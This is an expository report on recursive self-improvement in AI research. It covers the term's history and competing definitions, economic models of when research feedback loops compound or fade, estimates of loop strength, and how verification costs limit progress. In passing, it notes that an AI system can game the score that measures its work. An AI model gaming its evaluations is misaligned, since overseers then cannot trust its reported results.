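# Recursive self-improvement, compounding research and the cost of verification

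## What recursive self-improvement means and what a research loop consists of

Recursive self-improvement is feedback in which AI systems contribute to the research that produces more capable AI systems. This feedback occurs through ordinary research work. One round might start when a researcher at an AI company suspects that a model would learn faster if its learning rate (the size of the correction made after each batch of examples) followed a different curve during training. She writes the code for the new curve, or has it written by an agent, which is a language model that can run programs and act on the results over many steps. She trains two small models, one on each curve, and finds that the new curve gives a slightly lower error. Because training starts from random numbers, two runs on the same curve can differ by a similar amount, so she repeats the comparison several times and then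 once more at ten times the size. The improvement persists, and her team adds the change to the recipe for the company's next large model. Some months later, that model is writing code for a colleague's next idea.

AI systems already work at most stages of this cycle, though unevenly. According to the November 2026 *Technical primer* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies advanced AI, agents write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects AI systems also propose and test their own ideas, but people still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), from the American policy research organisation RAND, notes that several leading laboratories report that AI generates most of their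 new code, yet no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. This evidence is limited to what laboratories disclose, and the paper points out that none reports systematically on how much of a model's improvement traces back to ideas from AI. Based on what the companies have made public, automation is most extensive in writing code and running experiments, and least extensive in deciding what to try and judging whether it worked.

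### Good's argument and the three meanings of the term

The argument that such feedback could run away dates from 1965, when the British mathematician Irving John Good published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind.

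"Unquestionably" is too strong. Suppose each machine designs a better successor, but the first successor is 10 per cent better, the next 5 per cent, the next 2.5 per cent, and so on. However long this continues, no machine is ever more than about 22 per cent better than the first. Good's premises allow this case. To exclude it, he would need a further premise, that designers get better at finding improvements at least as fast as improvements get harder to find. The philosopher David Chalmers made a premise of this sort explicit in 2010. His "proportionality thesis", as quoted in Tom Cunningham's *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), is an empirical claim that could be false, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

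The phrase "recursive self-improvement" came well after Good, and its origin is unclear. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, with popularising it in texts of 2001 and 2008, and perhaps with coining it. Yudkowsky was describing a "seed AI", a program designed to understand and modify itself, and he expected dramatic consequences only once the program had reached general intelligence. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he recast Good's paragraph as a question about how much extra thinking a mind gets back when it invests its thinking in making better minds. The explosion then depends on this rate of return, which somebody might try to measure.

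A seed AI would rewrite itself, whereas in today's laboratories a company's models, staff and chips together produce a new model, which replaces the old one. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in the phrase is. For present systems, it is probably an organisation rather than a program.

People now use the term in at least three ways, perhaps because the original picture fits so loosely. Two economists who co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* sorted these usages in a note for METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Some people use the term whenever a model's capabilities feed back in any way into improving models. The note lists the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Elon Musk among them. The RAND definition, AI systems that contribute to their own improvement, also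 fits this usage. But Sarma and colleagues introduce it with an "if", as something yet to begin, even though they also find that AI already automates significant parts of AI research.

Others use the term only for feedback strong enough to accelerate progress. The researcher Nathan Lambert reserves it for growth faster than exponential. Still others mean full automation. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, apply the term to a system that autonomously designs and develops its own successor, and add that "we are not there yet". AISI also uses it for a process that needs no human intervention. Cunningham's collection shows that Clark has since used the term in two of these senses. His "maximalist" version is the autonomous design of a successor, and his "prosaic" version is a compounding speed-up in the productivity of the laboratories.

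People who agree on the facts can still disagree about whether AI is recursively self-improving, because they define the term differently. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (Rodriguez) reports METR's best guess that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year before, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. Dean Ball, an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), considers the METR study good evidence of what he calls weak recursion, in which a technology is a key input to making more and better versions of itself. For example, smiths used iron to make iron, and railways carried the material for more railways. He sees almost no evidence of strong recursion, in which a technology plans and executes the development of its successor on its own. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and Ball suspects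 that human researchers very often did the specifying. In an early test, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) likewise finds that AI cannot yet fully automate AI R&D.

From here on, this report uses "recursive self-improvement" broadly, to mean any contribution by AI systems to the research that produces more capable ones. This definition doesn't distinguish AI from much else, since nearly every technology has fed back into its own production, but it leaves open whether recursive self-improvement accelerates anything. "Self-sustaining acceleration" is a separate term for growth that keeps speeding up while human labour, compute (the supply of computer processing) and other outside inputs stay fixed. The inputs must stay fixed because a laboratory that doubles its pace after buying several times as many chips may owe the speedup to the chips.

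Full automation of research is also distinct from acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues stress that a laboratory could automate all its research and still slow down if ideas became scarce or experiments had to wait for chips. It could also speed up while still employing human researchers. They further distinguish the point at which AI can match human researchers at equal cost from the point at which companies let it do the work, because regulation or slow adoption may keep people employed after machines could replace them.

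### Throughput, progress and capability

Much of the published evidence on AI in research consists of counts of work, such as lines of code, experiments or hours of agent time. Research throughput is the amount of research work completed in a given time. Research progress is verified improvement in the technology. Capability is what a finished model can do. The three are easy to confuse because they often rise together.

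A team might try 20 changes to its training method each month and find that two hold up in a large run. Suppose agents then let it try 160, but the extra 140 are variants of ideas that the team would have dismissed at a glance, and still only two hold up. Throughput has risen eightfold, but progress is no faster, and the next model is no more capable than it would have been. A chart in *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports a similar rise at Anthropic, where code output per person reached eight times its earlier level by 2026. Progress may well have sped up too, but the amount of code doesn't show whether it did.

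Kirgis and colleagues came close to a real case of the same kind in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), an experiment that Salvaggio describes. They took research questions from papers that human teams had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet published. Agents without access to the papers had to design experiments, run them and evaluate the results, and the human researchers then graded the work. The agents managed the engineering but failed at the research. They did not use feedback well and did not start over when an approach had plainly failed. The results show that completing an experiment is not the same as producing a finding, though two case studies are thin evidence about agents in general, and newer models may do better.

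Progress and capability also don't always increase together. A company that learns to train the same model with half the compute has made progress, but if it just keeps the money it saves, its models will be no more capable than before. Another company might learn nothing new but use ten times as much compute on its next model, which will probably be more capable.

The usual measure of progress in methods is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability halves. Cunningham and colleagues offer a simple version, the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, at predicting text. Better algorithms cut that time by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year, a doubling every nine months. The estimates they collect vary with what is counted, from 1.5-fold a year for small models in pretraining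 (the long first stage of training, mostly on raw text) to 10-fold a year for the entire training process.

To measure capability, many forecasters use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI computes. It gives each model a single score based on many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. The calculation estimates the difficulty of the benchmarks and the ability of the models together, so two models can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks. Anthropic computes its own version, the AECI. A single score makes trends easy to draw, but it can hide the gap between a model's excellent programming and its mediocre judgement of experiments, which matters a good deal for a research loop.

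Economists connect such quantities with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in one input, with the other inputs held fixed. The elasticity of *Y* with respect to *X* is ∂ log *Y* / ∂ log *X*, and if *Y* = *X*^*a* it is *a*. With an elasticity of 0.5, one per cent more research effort brings about half a per cent more output, and doubling the effort brings 41 per cent more. Elasticities multiply along a chain. If a one per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency raises capability by 0.8 per cent, and a one per cent gain in capability raises research effort by 0.5 per cent, the elasticity of the whole chain is 0.4. Whether a loop compounds depends on such products and on the returns to research. Elasticities are awkward to apply to ECI points, because the index has no natural zero and so "one per cent more capable" means little on it.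 In their calibration, Cunningham and colleagues instead use the percentage by which research productivity rises for each extra point.

### Cheap and costly checks

Progress, as defined above, is verified improvement. Verification establishes whether a proposed change or result is correct and does what was wanted. Checks differ in how long they take, how much they cost, how reliably they give the right answer, and how closely what they measure matches what people want. The table compares five familiar checks by these properties, with rough orders of magnitude for time and money.

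| Check | Time per check | Money per check | Reliability | Closeness to what is wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit test (a short program that runs a piece of code and compares its output with the right answer) | Under a second | Almost nothing | High for the cases it covers | Misses whatever its author did not think to test |
| Formal proof, checked by computer | Seconds to hours | Cents to a few dollars | Nearly perfect | Exact, if the formal statement matches the intended one |
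| Small training run | Hours to days | Hundreds to thousands of dollars | Noisy, but repeats help | A gain may shrink or vanish in a large model |
| Frontier training run (one for a company's most capable model) | Weeks to months | Tens of millions of dollars or more | One run tests many changes at once, so credit is hard to assign | Close, though benchmarks still stand in for usefulness |
| Clinical trial | Years | Millions to hundreds of millions of dollars | High if large and randomised | Very close when it counts patients' recoveries, less so when it counts a blood marker |

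A cheap verifier is a check that is fast, inexpensive, automatic and reliable enough to run on many candidates. Unit tests and proof checkers are examples. A proof checker can quickly check a formally written proof that may have taken a mathematician years to find. Frontier runs and clinical trials are costly verifiers. Small training runs fall between the two, and laboratories rely on them as a proxy, which is a cheaper measurement used in place of the result that matters.

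Calling a test "cheap" leaves out how closely its result tracks real value, which depends on two things. ronbodkin (2026) separates them in a small model of AI research in *AI Takeoff*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. "Transfer" is the share of a small-scale gain that survives in a large run. "Validity" is how well the large run's score tracks real value. A laboratory can learn about transfer from its own large runs, since each produces a score. Validity is harder to learn about, because real value is hard to measure and a system can game the score. In this model, AI that outperforms top human experts arrives in February 2029 if AI's judgement about validity improves slowly, and in June 2027 if it improves as fast as its judgement about transfer. These dates come from one person's rough model and deserve little weight as predictions. The 20-month difference is more instructive,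 because it comes from a single assumption about checking.

For now, AI systems do best on tasks where a fixed, external test checks their results. *Recursive Self-Improvement*, an essay on Phil Schmid's website, argues that a system can search for improvements because it does not control how they are measured. Developers also use external checks in training, rewarding models for answers that a program can mark right or wrong, and Salvaggio credits this method with much of the recent gain in coding and mathematics. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect AI to help more with making finished models run efficiently, where checking a result takes few resources, than with designing new model architectures, where it takes many. They reason from first principles and provide no measurements.

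The burden of checking also grows with the volume of work. In a November 2026 letter to the British prime minister, AISI warned that agents may produce more code and experiments than people can check, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia. Companies would then have to give the checking to other AI systems, and an error those systems missed could affect the development of later models. The letter also lists factors that could slow progress, including models' inability to interpret ambiguous results on their own and shortages of compute and data.

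Specialists disagree about where the research loop leads. *When AI Builds AI* (January 2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, records their differences at a July 2025 workshop on how far the automation of AI research could go. One question is whether the loop compounds. Each improvement might bring the next one sooner without more people or chips, or the loop might only lift research to a faster but steady pace, or fade. A second question is how the need for checking affects the loop once agents can produce candidates far faster than anyone can test them at full size. A third, for forecasters, is what to infer when a trend steepens. Progress may be running early along the path they expected, or the model that gave them the path may be wrong.

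## When faster research compounds and when it fades

Good left open whether designers' ability to find improvements grows faster than improvements get harder to find. Economists model these two effects with a standard equation, which Charles Jones published in 1995. Cunningham and colleagues base their account of AI progress on it.

### Jones's equation and its three regimes

Let *A* stand for algorithmic efficiency and *R* for research effort. The speed at which *A* increases, written *Ȧ*, is

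*Ȧ* = *R*^*λ* × *A*^*φ*

The exponent *λ* (lambda) is the elasticity of this speed with respect to effort. It is below 1 if, for example, several teams make the same discovery. The exponent *φ* (phi) measures how past improvements affect new ones. It is positive if they help on balance, and negative if their main effect is to use up the good ideas.

A technology that doubles every year has a constant growth rate, *Ȧ*/*A*. Dividing the equation by *A* shows that the growth rate equals *R*^*λ* × *A*^(*φ*−1). Suppose effort stays fixed. If *φ* is below 1, the growth rate falls as *A* rises, and each doubling takes longer than the last. If *φ* is 1, doublings arrive at regular intervals. If *φ* is above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the one before. The table shows how long successive doublings take when the first takes one year.

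| *φ* | Kind of growth | Second doubling | Third doubling | Fourth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Slowing | 2 years | 4 years | 8 years |
| 0.5 | Slowing | 1.4 years | 2 years | 2.8 years |
| 1 | Exponential | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| 1.5 | Accelerating | 0.7 years | 0.5 years | 0.35 years |

In the bottom row, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into about 3.4 years. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for this growth, in which AI capabilities become infinite in a finite time. No physical system can do that, so *φ* would eventually have to fall. Self-sustaining acceleration is a weaker claim, since it could last for three doublings or for thirty.

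Real laboratories have not held their effort fixed. With *φ* below 1, growth stays constant only if effort keeps rising fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty. The two balance when *A* grows at *r* times the rate of *R*, where

*r* = *λ* / (1 − *φ*)

This ratio, *r*, is called the returns to research. If *r* is 1, efficiency doubles once each time effort doubles, and if *r* is 2, it doubles twice. High returns alone don't make progress accelerate. If a company's efficiency doubles twice each time its staff doubles, its progress will still slow when it stops hiring.

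### The path through AI capability

In Jones's equation, better technology does not increase research effort, but with AI it can. Better algorithms produce a more capable model from the same training compute, and a more capable model can do more of the research. Two more elasticities describe this effect. The first, *k*, is the percentage by which capability rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by one per cent. The second, *m*, is the percentage by which research effort rises when capability rises by one per cent.

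A one per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency then speeds up further discovery in two ways. It does so by *φ* per cent directly, as in the original equation, and by *λ* × *m* × *k* per cent through the extra effort. Growth accelerates if the sum exceeds 1. Subtracting *φ* from both sides and dividing by 1 − *φ* turns this condition into a product of three terms:

*G* = *r* × *m* × *k* > 1

*G* is the loop strength. The division assumes that *φ* is below 1, since otherwise progress would accelerate without help from AI. If the path from better algorithms to research effort had an elasticity of 0.4, as in the earlier example, returns to research would have to exceed 2.5 for the loop to sustain acceleration.

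The condition treats research effort as a single quantity that combines human researchers, AI systems doing research and the chips that run experiments. This lets Cunningham and colleagues use the history of human research to predict what AI research will achieve. Their prediction would be misleading if AI systems were good at finding different kinds of improvements than people find, or if they produced many more candidate improvements than anyone could check.

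None of the three terms has to stay constant, so a loop can compound for a while and then fade. Suppose a training run splits its compute equally between two processes, and AI helps researchers improve only the second. Making the second process ten times as efficient cuts the total compute needed by 45 per cent. Making it infinitely efficient cuts the total by 50 per cent, and then progress stops until somebody improves the first. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts. They can also end because an algorithm gets close to a natural limit. For example, a kernel, the low-level program that carries out calculations on a chip, can at most double its efficiency if it already uses half of the chip's capacity.

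### Putting numbers on the loop

Cunningham and colleagues estimate *r* by dividing the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of research effort. For efficiency, they use Ho and colleagues' (2024) estimate that pretraining algorithms became about three times as efficient each year. Staff at leading laboratories and the supply of AI chips also grew roughly threefold a year. Efficiency and research effort therefore grew at about the same rate, which makes *r* about 1.

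To estimate *k*, they define capability as the exponential of the ECI, so each extra point is the same proportional gain. They also assume that better algorithms and more training compute are interchangeable, so doubling either has the same effect on the finished model. The historical relation between compute and ECI scores gives a *k* of about 6.5, which means that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points and tripling it adds about 7. A different definition of capability would change *k* and *m* in opposite directions and leave their product, and therefore *G*, the same.

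With *r* at 1 and *k* at 6.5, the loop strength exceeds 1 if *m* is greater than 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Each additional ECI point would then have to raise research effort by about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would pass the threshold if switching to the newer model made its research about 15 per cent more productive.

The threshold falls roughly where one year's progress supplies the extra research effort needed for the next. With returns of 1, effort has to triple each year for algorithmic efficiency to keep tripling. A tripling of efficiency adds about 7 ECI points. If each point adds 15 per cent to research effort, 7 points compound to nearly triple it, and the laboratory could stop hiring and buying chips without losing speed. If each point adds less, the laboratory has to keep adding staff or chips to maintain the pace.

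Cunningham and colleagues compare the threshold with a rough estimate of what AI has contributed so far. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. They assume that AI did not clearly make researchers more productive at that time. By spring 2026, Anthropic staff surveyed for the system card of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold rise over 16 points is 9 per cent per point, which is below the threshold and implies a loop strength of about 0.56.

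This is poor evidence that the loop is too weak. The paper describes the fourfold figure as very likely an overestimate, because it rests on people's impressions of their own work. METR's survey of technical workers, also based on self-reports, found gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain over the same 16 points would be only about 4 per cent per point, which gives a loop strength of 0.28. Both figures also describe how much faster people complete their tasks, and human labour is only part of research effort. An engineer who writes code four times as fast may wait just as long for an experiment to finish.

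These errors all make the loop look stronger than it is, but the estimate of *r* could also be too low, which would make the loop look weaker. If progress across the entire training process is tenfold a year, as Ho (2026) estimates, and effort still only triples, *r* would be about 2.1. The threshold would then fall to 7 per cent per point, and the same 9 per cent would exceed it. The value of 6.5 for *k* may not apply to this broader measure of progress, but we shouldn't rely much on a conclusion that reverses when one input moves within its published range. Effort may also have grown faster than threefold. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months. If that added a lot of effort, *r* is lower than it looks.

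The value of *k* is also hard to estimate. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that better pretraining algorithms help large models more than small ones, with gains of about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale and 1.5-fold at small scale. Part of what looks like algorithmic progress may therefore depend on the growth in compute that accompanied it. If compute stopped growing, better algorithms might add fewer ECI points than in the past. But companies that expected ever more compute had little reason to look for algorithms that work well without that growth, and they might find some if they had to.

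METR considers the effect of capability on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain link. Cunningham and colleagues propose estimating it from budgets as well as surveys. A company that minimises its costs spends so that an extra dollar on any input buys the same amount of progress. Under constant returns to scale, the elasticity for each input then equals its share of the budget. On this reasoning, *m* is the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers, multiplied by a factor for how much extra capability is worth relative to extra copies. They estimate this factor at between 0.15 and 0.3 per ECI point. At 0.3, a laboratory would have to spend about half of its research budget on running AI researchers to reach the threshold, and at 0.15 even the entire budget would fall just short. The factor comes from 2023 work that combined studies of different tasks, and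 no laboratory publishes the spending share.

The paper argues that *m* is rising, whatever its present value. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, models that could barely help a researcher. An average over 16 points can therefore be much lower than the value for the latest ones. OpenAI's increased use of coding models suggests that the company finds them worth the chips they run on. Anthropic has also compared Claude's decisions with those of human researchers at points in real projects. Claude Mythos Preview made the better decision 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 per cent for the models of 2025. Two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" in their note for METR, and they don't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

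### What a loop below the threshold does

A loop that can't sustain an acceleration can still make research much faster. A short calculation with the same equations shows by how much. Suppose that the effort coming from outside the loop grows at a steady rate *d*. This includes new staff, new chips and whatever bigger training runs add by making the AI researchers more capable. Better algorithms add further effort at the rate *m* × *k* × *g*, where *g* is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency. On a steady path, *g* is *r* times the growth of all effort together:

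*g* = *r* × *d* + *G* × *g*

*g* = *r* × *d* / (1 − *G*)

Without the loop, *g* would be *r* × *d*. The loop multiplies the steady growth rate by 1/(1 − *G*). With *G* at 0.5, growth is twice as fast, because each gain leads to another half its size, and 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 2. Algorithms that would have become three times as efficient each year would instead become nine times as efficient, since doubling the growth rate means two triplings a year. With *G* at 0.75, growth is four times as fast, and at 0.9 it is ten times as fast.

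The formula assumes that *G* is constant and below 1, that outside inputs grow as they would have without the loop, and that growth has had time to settle, which can take years. Suppose *λ* and *r* are both 1, outside effort triples each year, and a laboratory suddenly acquires a loop with a strength of 0.5. After one year its algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast as before, and after two years 1.8 times as fast. Progress accelerates during this period, but only until it reaches a new steady rate.

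If the laboratory then stopped adding staff and chips, progress would slow. Under the same assumptions, each doubling of efficiency would take 1.4 times as long as the one before, compared with twice as long if there were no loop. The loop makes the slowdown gentler, but AI cannot replace the missing growth in staff and chips. If the loop strength were above 1, progress would continue to speed up even after the laboratory stopped hiring and buying chips.

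METR's best guess is that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. A loop strength of 0.5 would be enough to explain that, as would a faster increase in outside inputs without any loop, so the estimate doesn't show that the company has crossed the threshold. The two rough values for *G*, 0.28 and 0.56, imply an eventual pace of 1.4 and 2.3 times the pace without AI. The pace rises with *G*, and more steeply as *G* approaches 1. Going from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the pace, so near the threshold even an accurate measurement of *G* would leave a wide range of possible speeds.

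### Estimates from the history of research

Economists have measured the returns to research in many fields, and the results depend on which quantity they report. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues studied industries from agriculture to semiconductors. In terms of Jones's equation, they found *φ* below 1 throughout, which means that steady progress took ever more researchers. In their best-known example, doubling the number of transistors on a chip at the usual pace had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

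This result is evidence that research runs into diminishing returns, but it doesn't follow that a research loop must fade. The 18-fold rise in effort is about four doublings, and over the same four decades the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times. The returns to research, *r*, were therefore about 5, even though ideas kept getting harder to find. If better chips had increased research effort in proportion, progress would have accelerated.

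Software is harder to study because few kinds of software have a detailed record of performance over time, though computer chess is an exception. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* summarises a survey by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) of methods for estimating how effort turns into ideas. For computer vision, researchers at Epoch AI estimated an *r* of about 1.4, meaning that training efficiency doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of research effort. The plausible range for this and other areas of AI includes values above and below 1. These studies also find *φ* below 1, so software progress, like chip progress, would slow down if research effort did not grow.

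The uncertainty comes mainly from measuring research effort. One method uses the number of published papers in a field as a stand-in for the number of researchers, but ideas move between fields. Residual connections, which let information skip over layers of a neural network, came from computer vision and are now standard in language models. A count of papers about language misses the people who invented them. Counting only the staff and chips of leading companies also misses researchers, because these companies use academic work. If the number of uncounted researchers grew more slowly than the number counted, which is likely for universities, total effort grew more slowly than estimated and the estimate of *r* is too low. Other errors, such as attributing the effect of better data to better algorithms, can make the estimate too high for predicting what algorithm research alone would achieve.

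### The argument for a software-only explosion

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) considers a future in which AI does all the research on AI software while the number of chips stays fixed. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort doubles with each doubling of efficiency. This makes *m* × *k* equal to 1 and the loop strength equal to *r*. Since estimates of *r* for AI software are around 1 or somewhat higher, Eth and Davidson think it plausible that progress would accelerate without new hardware. Better software would also make each AI researcher more capable, which would strengthen the loop further.

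They can therefore be more optimistic about acceleration than the calibration above without contradicting it. The rough figure of 0.56 applies to a period in which AI only assisted people. Full automation would raise the loop strength to about 1 even if returns to research were no higher than Cunningham and colleagues assume. The dispute is about what happens after full automation, when many of the conditions behind the historical estimates no longer hold.

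*Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, from the research organisation Forethought, gives about a 50 per cent chance that software improvements alone could sustain accelerating progress. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) guess that there is a 60 per cent chance of more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and a 20 per cent chance of more than ten. A year of progress here means the combined gains from software and chips in a year at recent rates. These estimates are judgements informed by a model, and the range of *r* behind them includes values at which the loop fades.

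Critics question the assumption that *m* × *k* would reach 1. Research effort includes the chips that run experiments, and the number of chips does not grow in a software-only explosion. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing frontier models. If a third of effort comes from labour and the rest from compute, and each can partly replace the other, doubling the number of AI researchers raises total effort by only about 26 per cent. An *r* of 1.4 then gives a loop strength of just under 0.5. Whether the loop reaches 1 depends on how far clever researchers can make do with fewer or smaller experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this from laboratories' spending, but their findings were inconclusive.

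A different objection applies even if chips are plentiful. In Jones's equation, doubling the effort always raises the speed of progress by the same proportion, whether the laboratory has a hundred researchers or a hundred billion. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, considers this implausible. Research can't be scaled up by duplication as manufacturing can, because two teams that write the same paper have produced only one paper. Extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into useful pieces, do them at the same time and combine the results. Some steps also have to wait for others. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find changes, make them and test them, probably several times.

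Trammell therefore adds a ceiling on how much effort a field can use at once, which rises as people develop better ways of working in parallel. Software that coordinates teams of agents is one example. What happens next depends on how quickly this ceiling rises:

- If it rises at least as fast as research effort, the standard model's prediction holds and an explosion follows whenever *r* is high enough.
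- If it rises more slowly than effort but faster than the technology itself, an explosion still follows, only later.
- If it rises just fast enough to keep up ordinary exponential growth, automating research makes growth faster but doesn't make it accelerate indefinitely.

The slowest of these paths ends in a higher but steady pace, as a loop strength below 1 would, though for a different reason. Historical estimates of *r* can't distinguish between the paths, because researchers were usually too scarce in the past for the ceiling to matter. An *r* below 1 would still rule out an explosion with fixed inputs.

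AI researchers have some advantages here, because a new copy starts with everything the original knows, and copies can share code and results without training or introductions. Trammell expects this to raise the ceiling a great deal, but only once. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes and favour the same ideas. He suggests a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He still thinks automating research will probably lead to an explosion, and he argues that nobody can forecast its date without knowing how fast the ceiling moves. To find out, experimenters could give larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed period and see when adding agents stops helping.

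Some evidence exists on the returns to spending more on agents, though not yet on large groups of them. Researchers at METR had agents look for ways to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress more or less stopped once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Human contributors, at about $2,500 for each one per cent of speedup, were more expensive at the start but kept finding improvements for longer. This is consistent with agents quickly taking the easy gains, and it suggests that running more of the same agents would soon do little. It doesn't show how a more capable model would fare, which is the more important question for *m*. The agents' results also come from a single run.

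### When revenue buys more compute

The calculations so far treat the supply of compute as independent of AI progress. In practice, AI companies sell access to their models, and better models bring in more money, which buys more chips. This second loop makes growth in compute partly a result of AI progress. An acceleration that depends on that growth is not self-sustaining in the strict sense used so far, which holds compute fixed. For most people affected by AI, this distinction matters less than whether progress speeds up.

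Cunningham and colleagues show that the strengths of three loops add up. The first is the research loop, whose strength is *G*. In the second, income pays for more training compute and data, and in the third, it pays for the chips that run experiments and AI researchers. Suppose their strengths are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.3. Any one of them alone would fade, but together they total 1.1, which is above the threshold of 1, so growth accelerates. A laboratory that measured only its research loop could therefore conclude that it was below the threshold when the company as a whole was above it.

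Little is known about the real values. If training compute helps as much as the ECI data suggest, the loop through training compute would pass the threshold by itself once each extra ECI point raised spending on that compute by about 15 per cent, at constant prices. AI companies' revenue has grown roughly threefold a year, but investors still pay for most of their spending. Their budgets therefore depend largely on investors' expectations of future models, which can rise or fall faster than revenue. The link is weaker so far for the whole economy. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that the paper cites, nine in ten reported that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

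In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) analyse the general case of an economy with several research sectors. Progress in one sector, such as software, makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research everywhere. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, they assume that AI automates all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors. Output in their model becomes infinite, a singularity, within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if further tasks are automated fast enough.

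The six years depend on those assumptions, including the full automation of software research, which no laboratory has come close to achieving. The more useful finding is that a small amount of automation elsewhere can make up for a software loop that is too weak alone. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* explains that growth explodes if every dollar the economy spends on running AI eventually returns more than a dollar of output. Ordinary machines don't meet this condition in the long run, because each additional machine is worth less when the number of people to operate them is limited. AI could meet it to the extent that it replaces the operators too.

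Trammell and Korinek, who review the economics of advanced AI, conclude that automating production matters more for growth than automating research. Machines that can build more machines would be enough to raise growth dramatically. Automating research would speed up this change but might not be enough to cause it. Forethought's ranking for AI itself is similar. It gives a 50 per cent chance that progress could keep accelerating through better software alone, 65 per cent through better chip designs alone, and 80 per cent through the production of more chips alone.

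Loops through hardware are also slower. A better training method can go into the next model within months, but a chip factory or a power station takes years to build, and local residents can stop it. Opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures Cunningham and colleagues take from *The Economist*. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and spending on it can't rise that fast for long before taking up a large part of economic output. Unless AI has made the economy grow much faster by then, the money for further growth in compute will run out.

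## How the checking step limits the whole loop

The loop strength *G* represents research effort as a single quantity, but research happens in stages. Researchers or agents produce a candidate improvement, someone checks it, and the candidates that pass go into the next model. Checking can limit this loop in four ways. It takes time that producing candidates faster doesn't save, it lets some bad candidates through, it delays the use of good ones, and it is much easier for some kinds of improvement than for others.

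### Time that faster generation cannot save

Suppose one research cycle takes 100 hours, 60 for generating a candidate and 40 for checking it. If AI makes generation 20 times as fast, the 60 hours shrink to 3 and the cycle takes 43 hours, so the laboratory works 2.3 times as fast. Even if generation took no time, the cycle would still take 40 hours, so speeding up generation alone cannot make the laboratory more than 2.5 times as fast.

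This is Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 to explain how much a program gains from running on many processors. If a fraction *p* of the work becomes *N* times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes *S* times as fast, where

*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*N*)

*S* never exceeds 1/(1 − *p*), however large *N* becomes. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the formula to people working with AI agents. In its model, the part that stays slow is whatever is new about a task and needs human thought, so adding agents doesn't shorten it.

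Faster checking becomes more valuable as generation speeds up. After the 20-fold speed-up, checking takes 93 per cent of the cycle. Doubling the speed of generation again would save an hour and a half, while halving the checking time would save 20 hours. That would make the cycle almost twice as fast, compared with 1.25 times as fast before AI.

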